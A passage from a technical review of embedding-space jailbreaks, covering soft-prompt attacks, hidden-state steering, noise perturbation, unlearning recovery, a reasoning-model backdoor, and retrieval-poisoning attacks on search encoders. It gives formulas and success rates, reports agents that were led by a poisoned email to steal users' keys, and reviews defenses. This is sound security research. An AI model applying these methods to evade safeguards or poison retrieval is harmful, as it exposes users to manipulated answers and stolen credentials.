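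The attack also worked on requests that the search had not used. Schwinn and colleagues computed universal vectors on half of HarmBench and tested them on the other half, where the success rate was 91.6 per cent on Llama 2 and over 96 per cent on the two models with circuit breaking. Appending more vectors did not always help. In the first version, which also split the requests in half, the final universal attack on Llama 2 succeeded on 90.8 per cent of new requests with one appended vector but only 79.6 per cent with 20. A longer soft prompt probably fits the openings used in the search more closely, so it works less well on other requests.

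Schwinn and colleagues' comparison with fine-tuning is less convincing. They fine-tuned Llama 2 for 50 steps on 100 harmful conversations, after which it complied with 88.8 per cent of the test requests. The universal attack matched that after 9 steps and reached 91.6 per cent after 20, with considerably less memory and no examples of harmful answers. This is decent evidence that the attack needs few resources, but a gap of under three points on one model, against one short fine-tuning run, isn't enough to show that it is more effective. The first version of the paper also gives 88.8 per cent for fine-tuning, although it used different requests and scoring, so the figure may be left over from the earlier test. The broader comparison by Hossain and colleagues, described earlier, favoured fine-tuning.

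The quality of the answers is also in doubt. In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes repeated one phrase over and over. Schwinn and colleagues later found that text written under attack had lower perplexity than normal answers, meaning it was more predictable to the model. They took this as a sign that quality had not suffered, but repetitive text is also predictable.

### Recovering forgotten facts

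Attacking a model that has undergone unlearning is a different task, because the model has to produce a fact that the attacker doesn't supply. Schwinn and colleagues wrote 55 questions about Harry Potter for a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to forget the books. The original model answered 34.5 per cent correctly and the retrained one 3.6 per cent. The attack aimed only to make the model begin its response as if it were about to answer. When asked for the names of Harry's two best friends, the model gave Sarah and Tom without the attack, but Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger under it.

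The best attack brought the score back to 30.9 per cent, almost the level of the original model. But this comparison favours the attack, because the original model had one try per question, while the attacked model got credit if the right answer appeared after any of 100 steps, including in words decoded from its intermediate layers. With the final layer alone, the best score was 25.5 per cent. When Schwinn and colleagues asked the forgetful model each question 100 times, with a lot of randomness in its choice of words but no attack, it scored 27.8 per cent.

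Much of the recovery therefore came from trying repeatedly. The altered vectors also helped, because 9.7 per cent of the outputs that began as intended contained the right answer, compared with 3.6 per cent of the random samples. Combining the methods raised the score to 38.2 per cent. The experiment shows that unlearning had hidden many of the facts without removing them.

A second test used facts about invented authors, which the model could have learned only from fine-tuning. Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on these facts, made it unlearn some of them, and compared its answers with the correct ones using ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words that runs from 0 to 1. The attack raised the score from under 0.3 to about 0.5.

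Schwinn and colleagues also tried to extract text that a model had memorised in its original training. They computed a universal attack on 527 pairs of sentences from the first Harry Potter book, using the first sentence of each pair as the prompt and the second as the target. On 100 other pairs, the attack raised the ROUGE-1 score of Llama 3 8B from 0.11 to 0.22. This is weak evidence of extraction, because the attack might only have made the model write more like the book. Testing it on a similar book missing from the training data would help to show which explanation is right. They describe the result as preliminary.

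### Changing the request's own vectors

The fear that altering the request itself would destroy its meaning turned out to be exaggerated. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, append nothing and change the vectors already in the prompt. They add a penalty to the loss that grows as the vectors $E$ move away from their original values $E_0$:

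$$L(E) + \lambda \|E - E_0\|_2^2.$$

Over the 100 small steps of a search, each number in a vector changes by at most a few hundredths. On all four models tested, every altered vector was still closest to its original token. Projecting each vector onto its nearest token would therefore restore the user's original prompt and undo the attack.

Li and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 classified it as harmful. The table gives their results on AdvBench. The middle column shows their own run of Schwinn and colleagues' attack, and the last column shows a version of GCG.

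| Model | Existing vectors changed (%) | Vectors appended (%) | Tokens appended (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 78.7 | 46.2 | 29.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 71.7 | 49.2 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.7 | 18.3 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.6 | 18.1 | 23.5 |

On HarmBench, the new method also came first on every model, with between 37.5 and 50.0 per cent.

The new method had more attempts than the rival attacks, so the comparison does not show that attacking existing vectors works better than attacking appended ones. When a search ended in an apparent refusal, the new method restarted from the original vectors with a longer target that also included the start of a list or heading. It could restart up to three times, while the rival attacks ran only once.

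For the first search alone, Li and colleagues report only phrase-matching results. On that measure, it did worse than appended vectors on three of the four models. On Llama 2 with AdvBench, for example, it scored 21.7 per cent, while appended vectors scored 40.6 per cent. The extra searches and better targets may explain much of the advantage.

Phrase matching is a poor measure of success here, however. For Llama 3.2, it put the success rate of appended vectors on AdvBench at 82.7 per cent, but the two judges found only 18.1 per cent of the answers harmful. In some answers, the model agreed to help but then offered nothing dangerous. After the new attack, for instance, Llama 2 answered a request about a bomb with a list that began with flour, water, salt and baking soda. Across all models and both benchmarks, both judges rated 63.6 per cent of the new method's answers harmful. Another 19.0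 per cent contained no refusal phrases, but both judges rated them safe.

### Moving the hidden states

An attacker who runs the model can also wait until the vectors have passed through some of its layers. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*, do this without writing a target reply. They first collect hidden states from 140 harmful and 140 harmless instructions, then fit a classifier at each layer that estimates the probability that a hidden state $h$ belongs to a harmful one:

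$$P(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

The vector $w$ is a concept direction. Moving $h$ along $w$ raises the classifier's estimate of how harmful the instruction is, and moving it the opposite way lowers that estimate. From about the tenth layer onwards in Llama 2 and Vicuna, the classifiers were more than 95 per cent accurate on new instructions.

The attack makes the smallest change that brings the probability down to a chosen value $P_0$. For a classifier of this kind, a formula gives that change directly:

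$$\tilde{h} = h + \frac{\log\frac{P_0}{1-P_0} - b - w \cdot h}{\|w\|_2} \cdot \frac{w}{\|w\|_2}.$$

The refusal score in the toy model has the same form, with $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0$. Setting $P_0$ to one half moves token A by 0.80, to (0.28, 0.56), where the score is 0. The two signed steps covered 1.41 because they took a less direct route and went past the boundary. Xu and colleagues also go well past the boundary, setting $P_0$ to 0.01 per cent. They repeat the calculation at every layer where the classifier is accurate enough.

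This worked on all seven open models tested. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the answers useful for 84 per cent of the harmful instructions in one set of 50 and 90 per cent in another. On Llama 2 7B the figures were 92 and 96 per cent, compared with 40 and 38 per cent for appended vectors. RepE, an older way of finding a direction in the hidden states, reached 86 and 92 per cent, so the exact formula accounts for only a little of the advantage over appended vectors.

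Attacking a single layer was less reliable than attacking several. When Xu and colleagues changed only layer 10 of Llama 2, the estimated probability of harm dropped at that layer but rose again in the following layers. When they changed layers 10 to 13, the probability stayed low. Information about harmfulness evidently remains elsewhere in the hidden state, and later layers can use it to restore the refusal.

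The attack also brought back harmful answers from a version of Llama 2 that had undergone unlearning. Measured by phrase matching, it succeeded on 97 per cent of AdvBench requests, while three text attacks each succeeded on at most 9 per cent.

*Depth Charge* (2026) proposes that attacks tend to become more effective the deeper they reach into a model, because safety training affects only its shallower parts. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) compared several attacks on six small open models, and its results do not fit this rule neatly. Blending the hidden states of a harmful and a harmless request had an average success rate of 61 per cent, below the 81 per cent for appended vectors, but removing a refusal direction from the hidden states averaged 94 per cent. What an attack does to the hidden states seems to matter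 at least as much as how deep it goes.

### Random noise instead of a search

Dubey and colleagues propose an attack that adds random noise to every number in the prompt's embeddings and uses no gradient. If the model refuses, they draw new noise and try again. Each noise value comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, which they choose for each model by trying several values on a few requests.

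With enough attempts, this produced harmful answers to all 100 requests in the JailbreakBench collection on all six models. Llama 3.1 8B answered 8 of the requests without noise, and with noise it answered every request within 16 attempts, taking 1.8 on average. Qwen2.5 1.5B needed up to 160 attempts for a request.

The perfect score exaggerates the method's lead, because the researchers kept trying until they succeeded, whereas every rival method was stopped after 20 runs. Two of the six models also complied with at least 97 per cent of requests without any attack. The few requests that only noise could get a model to answer included a treatment plan for a patient with AIDS and a program that recommends investments, which a model could provide without doing much harm. But the result for Llama 3.1 is still striking for such a crude method.

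The noise was also surprisingly large. For Llama 3.1 it was about twice as long as the embeddings, yet the model still interpreted the requests correctly. This is probably partly because the noise is spread over 4,096 directions. Noise with $\sigma = 0.016$ in each of 4,096 numbers has a length of about 1.0, but it typically measures only 0.016 along any single direction, including the one towards a particular other token.

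By the same reasoning, noise should be a very inefficient way to lower a refusal score like the one in the toy model. It typically changes a weighted sum by $\sigma \|w\|_2$, while signed steps of the same size change it by $\sigma \sum_i |w_i|$, which can be up to 64 times as much for 4,096 numbers. Since noise works anyway, either many harmful requests lie close to the boundary between refusing and answering, or that boundary is much more irregular than a flat one. The attacker has to add enough noise to prevent a refusal, but not so much that the answers turn into nonsense or endless repetition.

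### How well the results agree

Later researchers have mostly obtained lower success rates for appended vectors than Schwinn and colleagues did:

| Test by | Model | Requests | What counted as success | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwinn and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | HarmBench | any of 20 outputs, one judge model | 100 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | HarmBench | one output, two judges agreeing | 39.4 |
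| Xu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 50 from AdvBench | a useful answer, according to GPT-4 | 40 |
| Dubey and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | JailbreakBench | any of 20 runs, one judge model with manual checks | 58 |

Stricter counting explains some of the gap, and the opening that Schwinn and colleagues seem to have supplied may also contribute. The three later groups were also testing the attack as a rival to their own, so they had less reason to look for its best settings. Dubey and colleagues even found that appended vectors reduced Mistral 7B's rate of harmful answers from 99 to 70 per cent, presumably because the vectors damaged answers that the model would have given anyway.

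A model with a low attack success rate for appended vectors can still be vulnerable to other embedding attacks. Against Llama 3.1 8B, 58 per cent of attacks with appended vectors succeeded in the test by Dubey and colleagues, while 93.8 per cent succeeded when Easley and Farquhar changed the request's own vectors.

Most of these models are small, and the newest, such as Qwen3 4B, date from 2025. The largest, Llama 3 70B, was still vulnerable. Larger and more recent open models may have stronger refusals, but these experiments did not test them.

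## The gap between vectors and words

An attacker who has found vectors that make a model comply can't type them into a chatbot. Projecting the vectors onto the nearest tokens gives a prompt that anybody could send, but in most experiments the attack then fails. Conversely, replacing a single word can move a vector much further than the perturbation radius that researchers usually allow.

### Two more tokens for the toy model

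The toy model in the previous section refused whenever the score $2x - y$ was above 0. Two signed steps took token A to the attack point (0, 1.2), where the model answered. Suppose the vocabulary also contains tokens C and D.

| Token | Vector | Score | Distance from attack point | Distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0.2) | 1.8 | 1.41 | 0 |
| C | (0.8, 0.9) | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| D | (−1.5, −0.5) | −2.5 | 2.27 | 2.60 |

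The token nearest to the attack point is C, which scores 0.7, so after projection the model refuses again. The attack point was only 0.54 from the boundary between answering and refusing, and projection moved it 0.85, almost straight towards that boundary. Token D would have worked, but it is the furthest of the three from the attack point. An attacker who compared token swaps directly, as GCG does, would find D at once, because the gradient predicts that replacing A with D changes the score by −4.3.

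Suppose a developer checks every point within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 from A. The score there never falls below $1.8 - 0.5\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.68, so the model always refuses. (The minimum of 0.3 in the previous section was for the maximum norm, which lets both numbers change by 0.5 at once.) But D lies outside the region the developer checked. If a user types D instead of A, the score falls to −2.5 and the model answers.

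### A reasoning model that never finishes

*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) contains the most thorough test of projection. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and sometimes stop to reconsider. The researchers put one extra vector $e$ in front of a maths problem and optimised it to make the model reconsider after every step, which kept the model from completing its answer.

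They took sample answers $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ and marked the set $P$ of positions where punctuation ends a step. They also chose a set $T$ of hesitant words, such as "Wait" and "But". The attack maximises the average probability that one of these words comes next:

$$J(e) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{j \in P} \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} p(t \mid e, \text{problem}, a_1, \ldots, a_j).$$

Twenty problems with sample answers were enough to train a vector that worked on new problems. With only one problem, the search still converged, but the vector worked poorly on others. On 50 school maths problems, R1-Llama, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, wrote an average of 921 tokens without the vector. With the vector placed before the input, it reached the 4,000-token limit every time and took about four times as long.

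The researchers then replaced the vector with its nearest token, and the attack loss went back to roughly where it had been before training. To find out why, they trained two successful vectors $e_1$ and $e_2$ from different random starts and tested points on the line between them:

$$e(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,e_1 + \alpha\, e_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Near both ends of the line the loss stayed low, so each vector could tolerate a small change, at least in that direction. After projection to the nearest token, the loss was high at every point on the line, including the two ends. The researchers conclude that projection moves the vector further than the attack can tolerate.

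Their next experiment suggests that distance is only part of the explanation. They added random noise to the vector at every training step to find one that tolerated larger changes. The search converged even when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, ten times the spread of the numbers in the model's embeddings. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, that noise has a length of about 12.8, compared with about 1.3 for a typical token embedding. Although the search converged with this much noise, projection still destroyed the attack.

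One possible reason is that the vector grew until it outweighed the noise, which would also have moved it further from every token. Another is that random noise moves the vector to an arbitrary nearby point, while projection always moves it to a real token, where ordinary training has shaped the model's behaviour. Very few tokens, if any, would make a model reason forever, so picking a token by distance is unlikely to find one that does.

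Projecting during the search didn't help either. The researchers projected the vector every 300 steps and continued the search. The loss fell after each projection but jumped at the next one, and the jumps didn't shrink. They also tried measuring distance in other ways, compressing the embeddings into fewer dimensions before comparing them, and using ten vectors instead of one.

The researchers eventually overwrote the embedding of a rare token with the attack vector, so that typing this token makes the altered model reason indefinitely. On four models and three sets of maths problems, every attacked answer reached the length limit. This is a backdoor, and like the doctored models described earlier, it depends on somebody else running the altered copy. The researchers expect the attacker to present the copy as a new, improved version, in which case comparing hashes won't expose it. The attack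 doesn't provide a prompt that would work on the unaltered model.

### When projection gives back the original prompt

If an attack moves the vectors only slightly, projection fails because it restores the prompt that the model refused, as it did with the attack by Li and colleagues in the previous section. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports that projection also recovered exactly the original tokens on every task for perturbations used in training.

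*MEMSAD* (2026), a study of malicious text planted in the memory of AI agents, gives a theoretical reason why finding the right tokens is harder than finding the right vector. In its setting, the smallest change to a vector that meets the attacker's goal is easy to compute if the network stays within a region where it behaves linearly. Finding the best tokens is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. This result concerns the best possible attack in the worst case, but attackers only need a prompt that is good enough, and GCG often finds one.

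### How far a word swap moves a vector

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) defines the two kinds of attack side by side. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, a text attack that appends $m$ tokens from the vocabulary $V$ can reach

$$\{\,(E(x_1), \ldots, E(x_n), E(t_1), \ldots, E(t_m)) : t_i \in V\,\},$$

while an embedding attack with radius $\varepsilon$ can reach

$$\{\,(E(x_1) + \delta_1, \ldots, E(x_n) + \delta_n) : \|\delta_i\|_p \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

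The second set contains only sequences of $n$ vectors, so it excludes the appended tokens however large $\varepsilon$ is. The paper proposes the second set for training because searching the first takes too much computation to repeat throughout a training run.

Even if the attacker only swaps tokens, so that the number of vectors stays the same, a swap can move an embedding much further than the perturbations used in training. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) trains GPT-2 with perturbation radii of 5, 7.5 and 10 per cent of the average length of a token embedding. Vectors with thousands of entries tend to be nearly at right angles to one another, an approximation that *LLaCO* (2026) uses in designing a text generator that works on embeddings. Two embeddings of average length at right angles are 1.41 times that length apart, or 14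 times the largest of these radii. Even at an angle of 60 degrees, the distance would be ten times the largest radius.

Measurements on a small model are consistent with this. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares all 30,522 token embeddings of BERT-tiny. In the maximum norm, the closest pair is 0.030 apart, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106. The study tests radii of 0.001 to 0.002, which are too small to include any token swap, so the original is the only real text the tests cover.

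The two sets of attacks therefore overlap, but neither contains the other. Both include the unaltered prompt, and a larger radius would bring some swaps into the embedding set. This holds only for embedding attacks with a limited radius, because an attacker who can choose any vectors in any number of positions can choose the vectors of any text.

A developer can't solve the problem just by choosing a larger radius. *SemRoDe* (2024), a method for resisting word substitutions, points out that the size of the change depends on the pair of words, so the radius is hard to set in advance. The usual radius of 0.5 is small compared with these changes. In the toy model, the radius around A would have to be 2.60 to include D, and it would then also include C. A model trained to refuse everything within that radius would refuse C and D even when somebody used them innocently.

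### Searching close to real tokens

Instead of projecting only at the end, an attacker can keep the search close to real tokens from the start. Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, add a penalty to the loss for moving away from the average token embedding $\bar{e}$:

$$L(e) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \|e_i - \bar{e}\|_2^2.$$

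The average is close to zero in the models they tested, so the penalty mainly keeps the vectors short. After the search, they replace each vector with its nearest token as usual.

Whether the penalty helps depends on its strength, $\lambda$. In the toy model, the average of A, C and D is (0.1, 0.2). With the score replacing the loss and $\lambda = 2$, the search settles at (−0.9, 0.7). The nearest token is now D, so the attack still works after projection. With $\lambda = 4$, the search settles at (−0.4, 0.45), which is nearest to C, and the model refuses.

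Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, restrict the search to mixtures of real tokens. Each position has a weight $x_k$ for every token $k$ in the vocabulary. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the model receives a blend of rows of $E$. If $g_k$ is the gradient of the loss for weight $x_k$, one step of the search is

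$$x_k^{(t+1)} = \frac{x_k^{(t)}\, e^{-\eta g_k}}{\sum_l x_l^{(t)}\, e^{-\eta g_l}},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Multiplying by an exponential keeps every weight positive, and dividing by the sum makes them add up to 1 again. After each step, the attack picks the token with the largest weight at every position, tests the resulting text, and remembers the best one so far.

In the toy model, the gradients are the scores of the three tokens. From equal weights with $\eta = 0.5$, a single step raises the weight of D to 76 per cent, so this search finds the token that projection missed.

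A mixture can still mislead the attacker. A blend of 55 per cent A and 45 per cent D scores about −0.14, so the model answers it, but the model refuses A, the token with the largest weight. Biswas and colleagues found that this kind of error remained large in an earlier method based on mixtures, so they added terms to the loss that reward putting nearly all the weight on one token.

The two papers share several authors and use the same test, which consists of 50 requests from each of four collections. An attack counts as successful only if one judge model classifies the answer as harmful and another gives it a harm score above 10. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded once each method had produced real tokens.

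| Model | Schwinn and colleagues, projected | Chacko and colleagues | Biswas and colleagues | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0 | 31.5 | 14.5 | 10.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.0 | 48.0 | 25.5 | 21.0 |
| Falcon 7B | 13.0 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 45.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.5 | 60.5 | 54.5 | 45.0 |
| MPT 7B | 17.0 | 42.0 | 39.0 | 42.0 |

The first column shows the success rate after projection for an attack that ignores real tokens during the search. On Llama 2, the rate is 5 per cent, compared with between 39 and 100 per cent for appended vectors in the tests described earlier. Those tests used other requests and judges, so the exact drop is unknown, but it is clearly large. Mistral's refusals are weak, so the attack probably contributed little to the 24.5 per cent rate on that model.

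Both newer methods keep a useful share of their success, though the penalty accounts for only part of the success in the second column. Without the penalty, Chacko and colleagues' attack on Llama 2 still succeeded 26.5 per cent of the time, more than five times the rate for projected vectors from the older attack. Other changes, such as limiting the gradient's size and adjusting the step size during the search, must explain most of that improvement. The penalty mattered more on Vicuna, where it raised the success rate from 17.5 to 48 per cent.

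Search over mixtures is also useful against models that don't chat. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) uses it on process reward models, which grade the steps of a mathematical argument, because real attackers can't supply arbitrary vectors. Adding 100 optimised tokens raised one model's average score from 0.237 to 0.954, but the same approach lowered another's from 0.658 to 0.437, so here too, success in the search doesn't reliably carry over to real tokens. Instead of choosing the nearest token, *CCJA* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses the output layer of a second language model to turn altered vectors into readable text.

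### What this means for someone who can only type

A successful embedding attack shows that the model can still produce the forbidden answer when given certain vectors, but it doesn't show that there is a prompt with the same effect.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a version of this for steering, an attack that adds a fixed vector to the hidden states. There are only countably many prompts, so the hidden states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Under the proof's conditions, a steered state has zero probability of matching one of these points. Even if an attacker chooses the vector to force a match at one position, the states almost surely differ at the next.

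They also tried to recover prompts from the hidden states of three small models. Their method tests every token in the vocabulary at each position. It recovered the exact prompts from ordinary states, but it found no match for steered states, even at the first position. The closest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, and the model responded normally to that prompt.

The proof rules out only an exact match. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt could come, and an attacker needs only the same kind of answer, not the same hidden state. In one simple attack, they supplied the first word of a compliant reply, which is an ordinary token. On Llama 3 8B, this raised the success rate from 3.8 to 92.8 per cent, close to the 99 per cent for steering. On a version of the model with latent adversarial training, the same attack never succeeded, while steering succeeded 91 per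 cent of the time. These figures come from phrase matching, and other text attacks may still work on the second model, but the steering result did not predict whether this text attack would succeed.

Embedding attacks can help predict how often text attacks will succeed across different models. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) compared fast tests with a combination of six text attacks on 33 open models. The combined attack tried 727 prompts for each request and took 1,731 seconds on average, while an embedding attack took about 5 seconds. Embedding attacks predicted the combined attack's success rate well. Asking the harmful questions directly was usually better for ranking models from most to least robust, provided there were at least 50 questions, and its rank correlation reached 0.94 across model families.

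These correlations probably arise because some models have weaker safeguards against most attacks. Che and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested unlearning, where three factors accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in success across eleven attacks. A developer can therefore use an embedding attack to decide which of several models needs closer testing. The attack is much less useful for predicting whether a particular user could get a particular answer by typing.

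A failed embedding attack doesn't prove that a model is safe either. If the attack had a small radius, it didn't cover swaps such as A for D. An attack without a radius could in principle reach every prompt of the same length, but a gradient search explores only a small part of the space. The search can even fail on requests that the model would have answered without an attack, as happened with Mistral in the tests by Dubey and colleagues.

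## Attacks on sentence embeddings in search, safety filters and image generators

Vectors that make a chatbot comply rarely still work once they are projected onto real tokens. Attackers who write text have much more control over the sentence embeddings used by search engines, some safety filters and some image generators, because they only have to find words that bring a single vector close to their target.

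Most of these systems compare vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose a helpful passage lies at 30 degrees from a search query (a similarity of 0.87) and an advertisement lies at 80 degrees (0.17). If added words turn the advertisement's vector to 20 degrees from the query, its similarity rises to 0.94 and it moves to the top of the list. The search program doesn't check the advertisement's text again, so the mistake goes uncorrected. If a chatbot answers from the search results, the advertisement also ends up in its prompt. A filter that classifies the vector, or an image generator that draws from it, is no better able to detect the error.

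### Passages written to be found

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, tested how high an attacker can push an unwanted passage in search rankings. The attacker has the weights of the encoder (the model that produces the embeddings) and can add passages to the collection, but can't read the collection or change the encoder. Each added passage is the attacker's message followed by 100 optimised tokens.

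If the passage has the embedding $p$ and the queries have the embeddings $q_1, \ldots, q_n$, the average similarity by dot product is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \cdot p = \bar{q} \cdot p,$$

where $\bar{q}$ is the average query. The attacker can therefore aim at a single vector, however many queries there are. If all the vectors have length 1, the best passage points along $\bar{q}$, and its average similarity to the queries equals the length of $\bar{q}$. Queries about one subject point in similar directions and have a long average. The average of 25 queries at right angles to one another would be only 0.2 long, so no single passage could be very similar to all of them.

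The attack, GASLITE, searches for tokens that bring $p$ close to $\bar{q}$. It chooses token swaps in much the same way as GCG, but discards any token sequence that changes when converted to text and back, because the attacker can insert only text. An older attack did worse largely because it lacked this check. On the E5 encoder, the older attack's passages reached the top ten for 35 per cent of queries, compared with 59 per cent for pasting the query into the passage.

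Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine encoders on a collection of 8.8 million passages. When they inserted several passages, they sorted the queries into groups and aimed one passage at each group.

| What the attacker has | Passages inserted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The exact query | 1 | Ranked first for all 50 queries on every encoder |
| Half of the queries about one subject | 10 | In the top ten for more than half of the other queries on six encoders |
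| 25,000 queries on all subjects | 100 | In the top ten for 5 to 20 per cent of new queries on most encoders |

They also calculated how well an embedding attack would do if the attacker could put $\bar{q}$ itself into the database. For queries about one subject, real text achieved most of that success on every encoder. Having to use words instead of arbitrary vectors gives chatbots some protection, but it hinders the attacker little here. One likely reason is that the attacker has to match only one vector and has 100 tokens to do it with. Pooling may also help, because if the sentence embedding is roughly a blend of contributions from its tokens, the attacker can improve the match one token at a time.

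In another experiment, they advertised an imaginary phone that deletes its owner's most important photos. Ten plain copies of the advertisement never reached the top ten results for new questions about which phone to buy, while ten optimised copies reached it for 76.2 per cent of the questions. The iPhone appeared in the top ten for 75 per cent, but its keywords were in about 115,000 passages.

A passage that ranks high in a search doesn't necessarily change a chatbot's answer. Ben-Tov and Sharif inserted ten passages disparaging Harry Potter into the text of the seven novels, which they had loaded into a chat program. The program retrieved at least one of these passages for 13 of 20 questions, but only 7 of the 20 answers turned negative.

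The researchers then adapted the attack to two defences. The first was a perplexity filter, which checks the text. Passages optimised to read more fluently kept most of their success against it. The second defence removed passages with unusually long vectors. Some encoders compare texts by dot product without dividing by the vectors' lengths, so a very long vector can score highly on many queries. Encoders that use cosine similarity don't have this weakness. On one dot-product encoder, a single passage had reached the top ten for every new query about its subject. The filter stopped this attack, and a version that penalised long vectors reached the top ten for only 9.6 per cent of the queries. The vector filter held up better in these tests, but they used different encoders, and Ben-Tov and Sharif expect that a better-tuned attack would succeed more often.

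### Attacking an encoder through its API

GASLITE needs the encoder's weights, which companies such as OpenAI don't publish. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, used only an API that returns the embedding of any text sent to it. They put ten optimised tokens in front of a malicious instruction and tried to get the combined text into the top five results for a known query.

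Their search starts by giving every token the same probability at each of the ten positions. It draws 5,000 random sequences, measures their similarity to the query and keeps the best fifth. If $\hat{p}_i(v)$ is the share of those sequences with token $v$ at position $i$, the new probability is

$$p_i^{\text{new}}(v) = (1-\alpha)\,p_i(v) + \alpha\,\hat{p}_i(v),$$

with $\alpha = 0.55$. After 30 rounds, most of the probability should be on tokens that work. This takes 150,000 requests, which cost 21 cents per query on one of OpenAI's encoders.

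The study's main results come from testing one encoder on all 11 datasets and all 8 encoders on a single set of financial questions. Each dataset had 100 queries, with one text inserted per query. The malicious instruction alone never reached the top five results. With five to ten added tokens, it nearly always reached them on seven of the datasets. On two harder datasets, about 15 tokens typically raised the success rate above 80 per cent.

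The size of the collection made no visible difference, but the attack tended to succeed when the competing honest passages were less similar to the query. On the collection of 8.8 million passages that Ben-Tov and Sharif also used, the fifth-best honest passage had an average similarity to the query of 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. Attackers should therefore find it easiest to target questions that no honest passage answers well.

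Chang and colleagues also scattered the optimised tokens at random through the text. Two encoders still ranked the text in the top five more than 90 per cent of the time, which fits the idea that each token makes its own contribution regardless of position. On OpenAI's encoder, the success rate fell to 6 per cent, but an attacker could account for the positions when optimising the tokens.

This attack is built for a particular query, but a real attacker may know only its subject. *TROPT* (2026), a software framework for such searches, covers that case. Ten passages optimised on 61 queries had success rates of 72 to 76 per cent on 62 other queries, and one version of the attack needed only API access.

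Attackers need to know or correctly guess which encoder a system uses. Tokens that Chang and colleagues optimised on the smallest Qwen encoder worked on the larger ones but succeeded only 10 per cent of the time on OpenAI's. Tokens optimised on OpenAI's encoder transferred better, averaging 74 per cent. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports a similar contrast on 156,777 technical documents from a security company. Passages written for general security texts and a different encoder never appeared in the search results, while passages optimised on the right encoder ranked first or second in all three scenarios tested. Keeping the encoder secret therefore helps, but a few public models are so widely used that attackers may guess the right one.

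What happens after retrieval depends on the system. In one test by Chang and colleagues, a user asked an ordinary question about a collection of emails, one of which was malicious, and AI agents built on GPT-4o searched the collection for an answer. The agents often reworded the question before searching, but the malicious email still ranked among the top five results. In up to 80 per cent of runs, a group of cooperating agents then ran the attacker's program and copied the user's secret login keys. A single GPT-4o agent did so in only 2 to 4 per cent of runs. GPT-4o is an old model, so these percentages may not apply to current agents, but using a better chatbot does not keep the email out of the search results.

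Chang and colleagues didn't test systems that also match keywords or use a second model to reorder the results. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) suggests these additions matter. In its tests, perplexity filters and detectors of outlying vectors were too weak on their own, and combining defences in the search system and the chatbot gave the best protection.

### Joining text or averaging vectors

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess et al., 2025) tests nearly the same defence on text and on vectors. Both versions cut each document into fragments, form every possible group of a given size, run a separate search for each group and take a vote across the results. The text version joins the fragments in each group and embeds the combined text, while the vector version, RAGPart, embeds each fragment separately and averages the embeddings.

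Joining the fragments as text before embedding them failed against every attack tested, while averaging the fragments' separate embeddings consistently reduced the attacks' success. Optimised tokens in one fragment can still dominate the embedding of the joined text, but when the encoder reads each fragment separately, they affect only one of the vectors in the average. Averaging reduced ordinary search quality slightly more than joining the text did.

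Suppose a document has five fragments, two of them poisoned, and the groups contain three fragments each. Nine of the ten possible groups contain at least one poisoned fragment, but only three contain both. The attacker therefore wins the vote by nine to one if one poisoned fragment is enough to spoil a joined text, but loses by seven to three if it takes two to spoil an average. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume in their analysis that it takes two to spoil an average, and their experiments are consistent with this.

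They argue that an attacker who knew about the averaging would need vectors of unusual length, which a defender could detect. This is plausible if only a few fragments are poisoned. But an attacker who writes the whole document can put optimised tokens in every fragment, and the average of vectors that point towards the query also points towards it. One attack they tested spread its tokens through the document but didn't optimise them against the average, so the defence still lacks a proper adaptive test.

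Defences of this kind cannot stop a passage that is relevant but false. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document stating that the capital of France is Berlin. Its embedding belongs close to that of a question about the French capital, so there is no displaced vector to detect.

### A common direction in safety filters

Some safety filters for chatbots are small classifiers that take a sentence embedding and estimate whether the text is harmful. They need much less computation than a second language model, but they inherit a peculiarity of the encoders that produce the embeddings.

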